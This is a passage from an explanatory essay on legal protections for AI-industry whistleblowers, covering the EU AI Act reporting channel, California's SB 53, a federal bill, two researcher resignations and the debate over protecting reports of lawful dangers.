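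The European Union's AI Office opened an online channel in November 2025 where people can report breaches of the AI Act, anonymously and in any official EU language. The EU's whistleblower directive was due to cover such reports from August 2026. The directive protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. Unlike the American laws described here, it also protects people who go to the press in some circumstances, for instance if the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent. However, the directive covers only breaches of EU law, so it doesn't help someone who reports a danger that is legal.

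### Two resignations

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years as a researcher. According to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026), 100 million people saw his social media posts warning about AI. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that companies under pressure to race have to cut corners, and he gave up his equity to leave. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called OpenAI's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls.

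In legal terms, Coxon was a public critic, although Mills's headline called him a whistleblower. He addressed the public, and neither SB 53 nor the federal bill covers such statements. He mostly described the danger of a race between companies, which is lawful, and calling a culture broken is an opinion. He also left by choice, so there was no retaliation for a court to undo. If a former employee told California's Attorney General that a particular model card had left out a particular test result, someone could investigate that report. Whether the law protected the person would still depend on the details, since SB 53 refers to employees and does not mention former ones.

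Public criticism can achieve things that a confidential report can't. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse) cites a report that Coxon's resignation was the main motive for a bipartisan AI safety bill that senators were negotiating. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic's head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. That reply counts in Anthropic's favour, because a company that wanted to silence its staff would not have tolerated it.

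A critic who respects confidentiality can't publish test results or internal messages, so readers have to judge the person's credibility instead of the evidence. An official who receives a protected report can ask for the documents.

### Reporting a danger that breaks no law

The most disputed part of these proposals is whether the law should protect people who report dangers that break no law. The argument for protecting them is that the law lags behind the technology. Bullock and Arnold imagine a developer whose safety test shows that a new model can, with a little manipulation, plan devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from rivals, the company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to bypass, and publicly misstates the test results. When they wrote in 2025, it was unclear whether this was illegal. SB 53 has since banned the misstatement, but releasing the model with poor safeguards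 may still be lawful if the company's safety framework is vague enough.

Congress already protects some workers who report dangers that involve no violation of law, including federal employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health or safety and railroad workers who report hazardous conditions. New York's general whistleblower law also covers such dangers.

Developers can reasonably object that "danger" is a matter of opinion. If Hubinger agrees with Coxon, plenty of other staff presumably do too, and a law that protected anyone who thought AI was dangerous would make much of the workforce hard to dismiss. The words "substantial and specific" are meant to prevent this. They wouldn't cover a claim that "AI could destroy humanity", but they should cover a report that "on 3 March the model gave testers working instructions for a nerve agent, and managers have scheduled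 its release for Friday".

The other objection is that protecting whistleblowers could expose trade secrets and security weaknesses. A disgruntled employee could give a rival the company's training methods and claim to be a whistleblower, and a report on a weakness in a developer's defences would be useful to a thief. The federal bill addresses most of this risk by protecting only disclosures made to officials, to Congress or within the company. Reports to officials could still leak, so the office that receives them would need secure systems and staff who know which details to leave out of written records.

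Employees also need protection from trade secrets suits, like the one Theranos threatened. Since 2016, federal law has given immunity to anyone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to an official solely to report a suspected violation of law. That immunity doesn't cover reports of dangers that break no law. The federal bill bans retaliation in employment and overrides contracts, but it doesn't extend the immunity, so a developer might still sue a former employee over the documents attached to a report. Congress could close this gap with a short amendment to the 2016 law.

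With those limits, the case for protection looks stronger than the case against. Developers would lose very little if officials learned of a specific danger in confidence, and they already send summaries of some of the same risks to California. The harder choice is whether to protect people who go to the press. Laws that exclude press disclosures leave an employee with nowhere to turn if officials ignore the report. The EU usually protects such disclosures only as a last resort. That approach would suit AI if it protected revealing that a danger exists, but not revealing technical details that would help someone exploit it.
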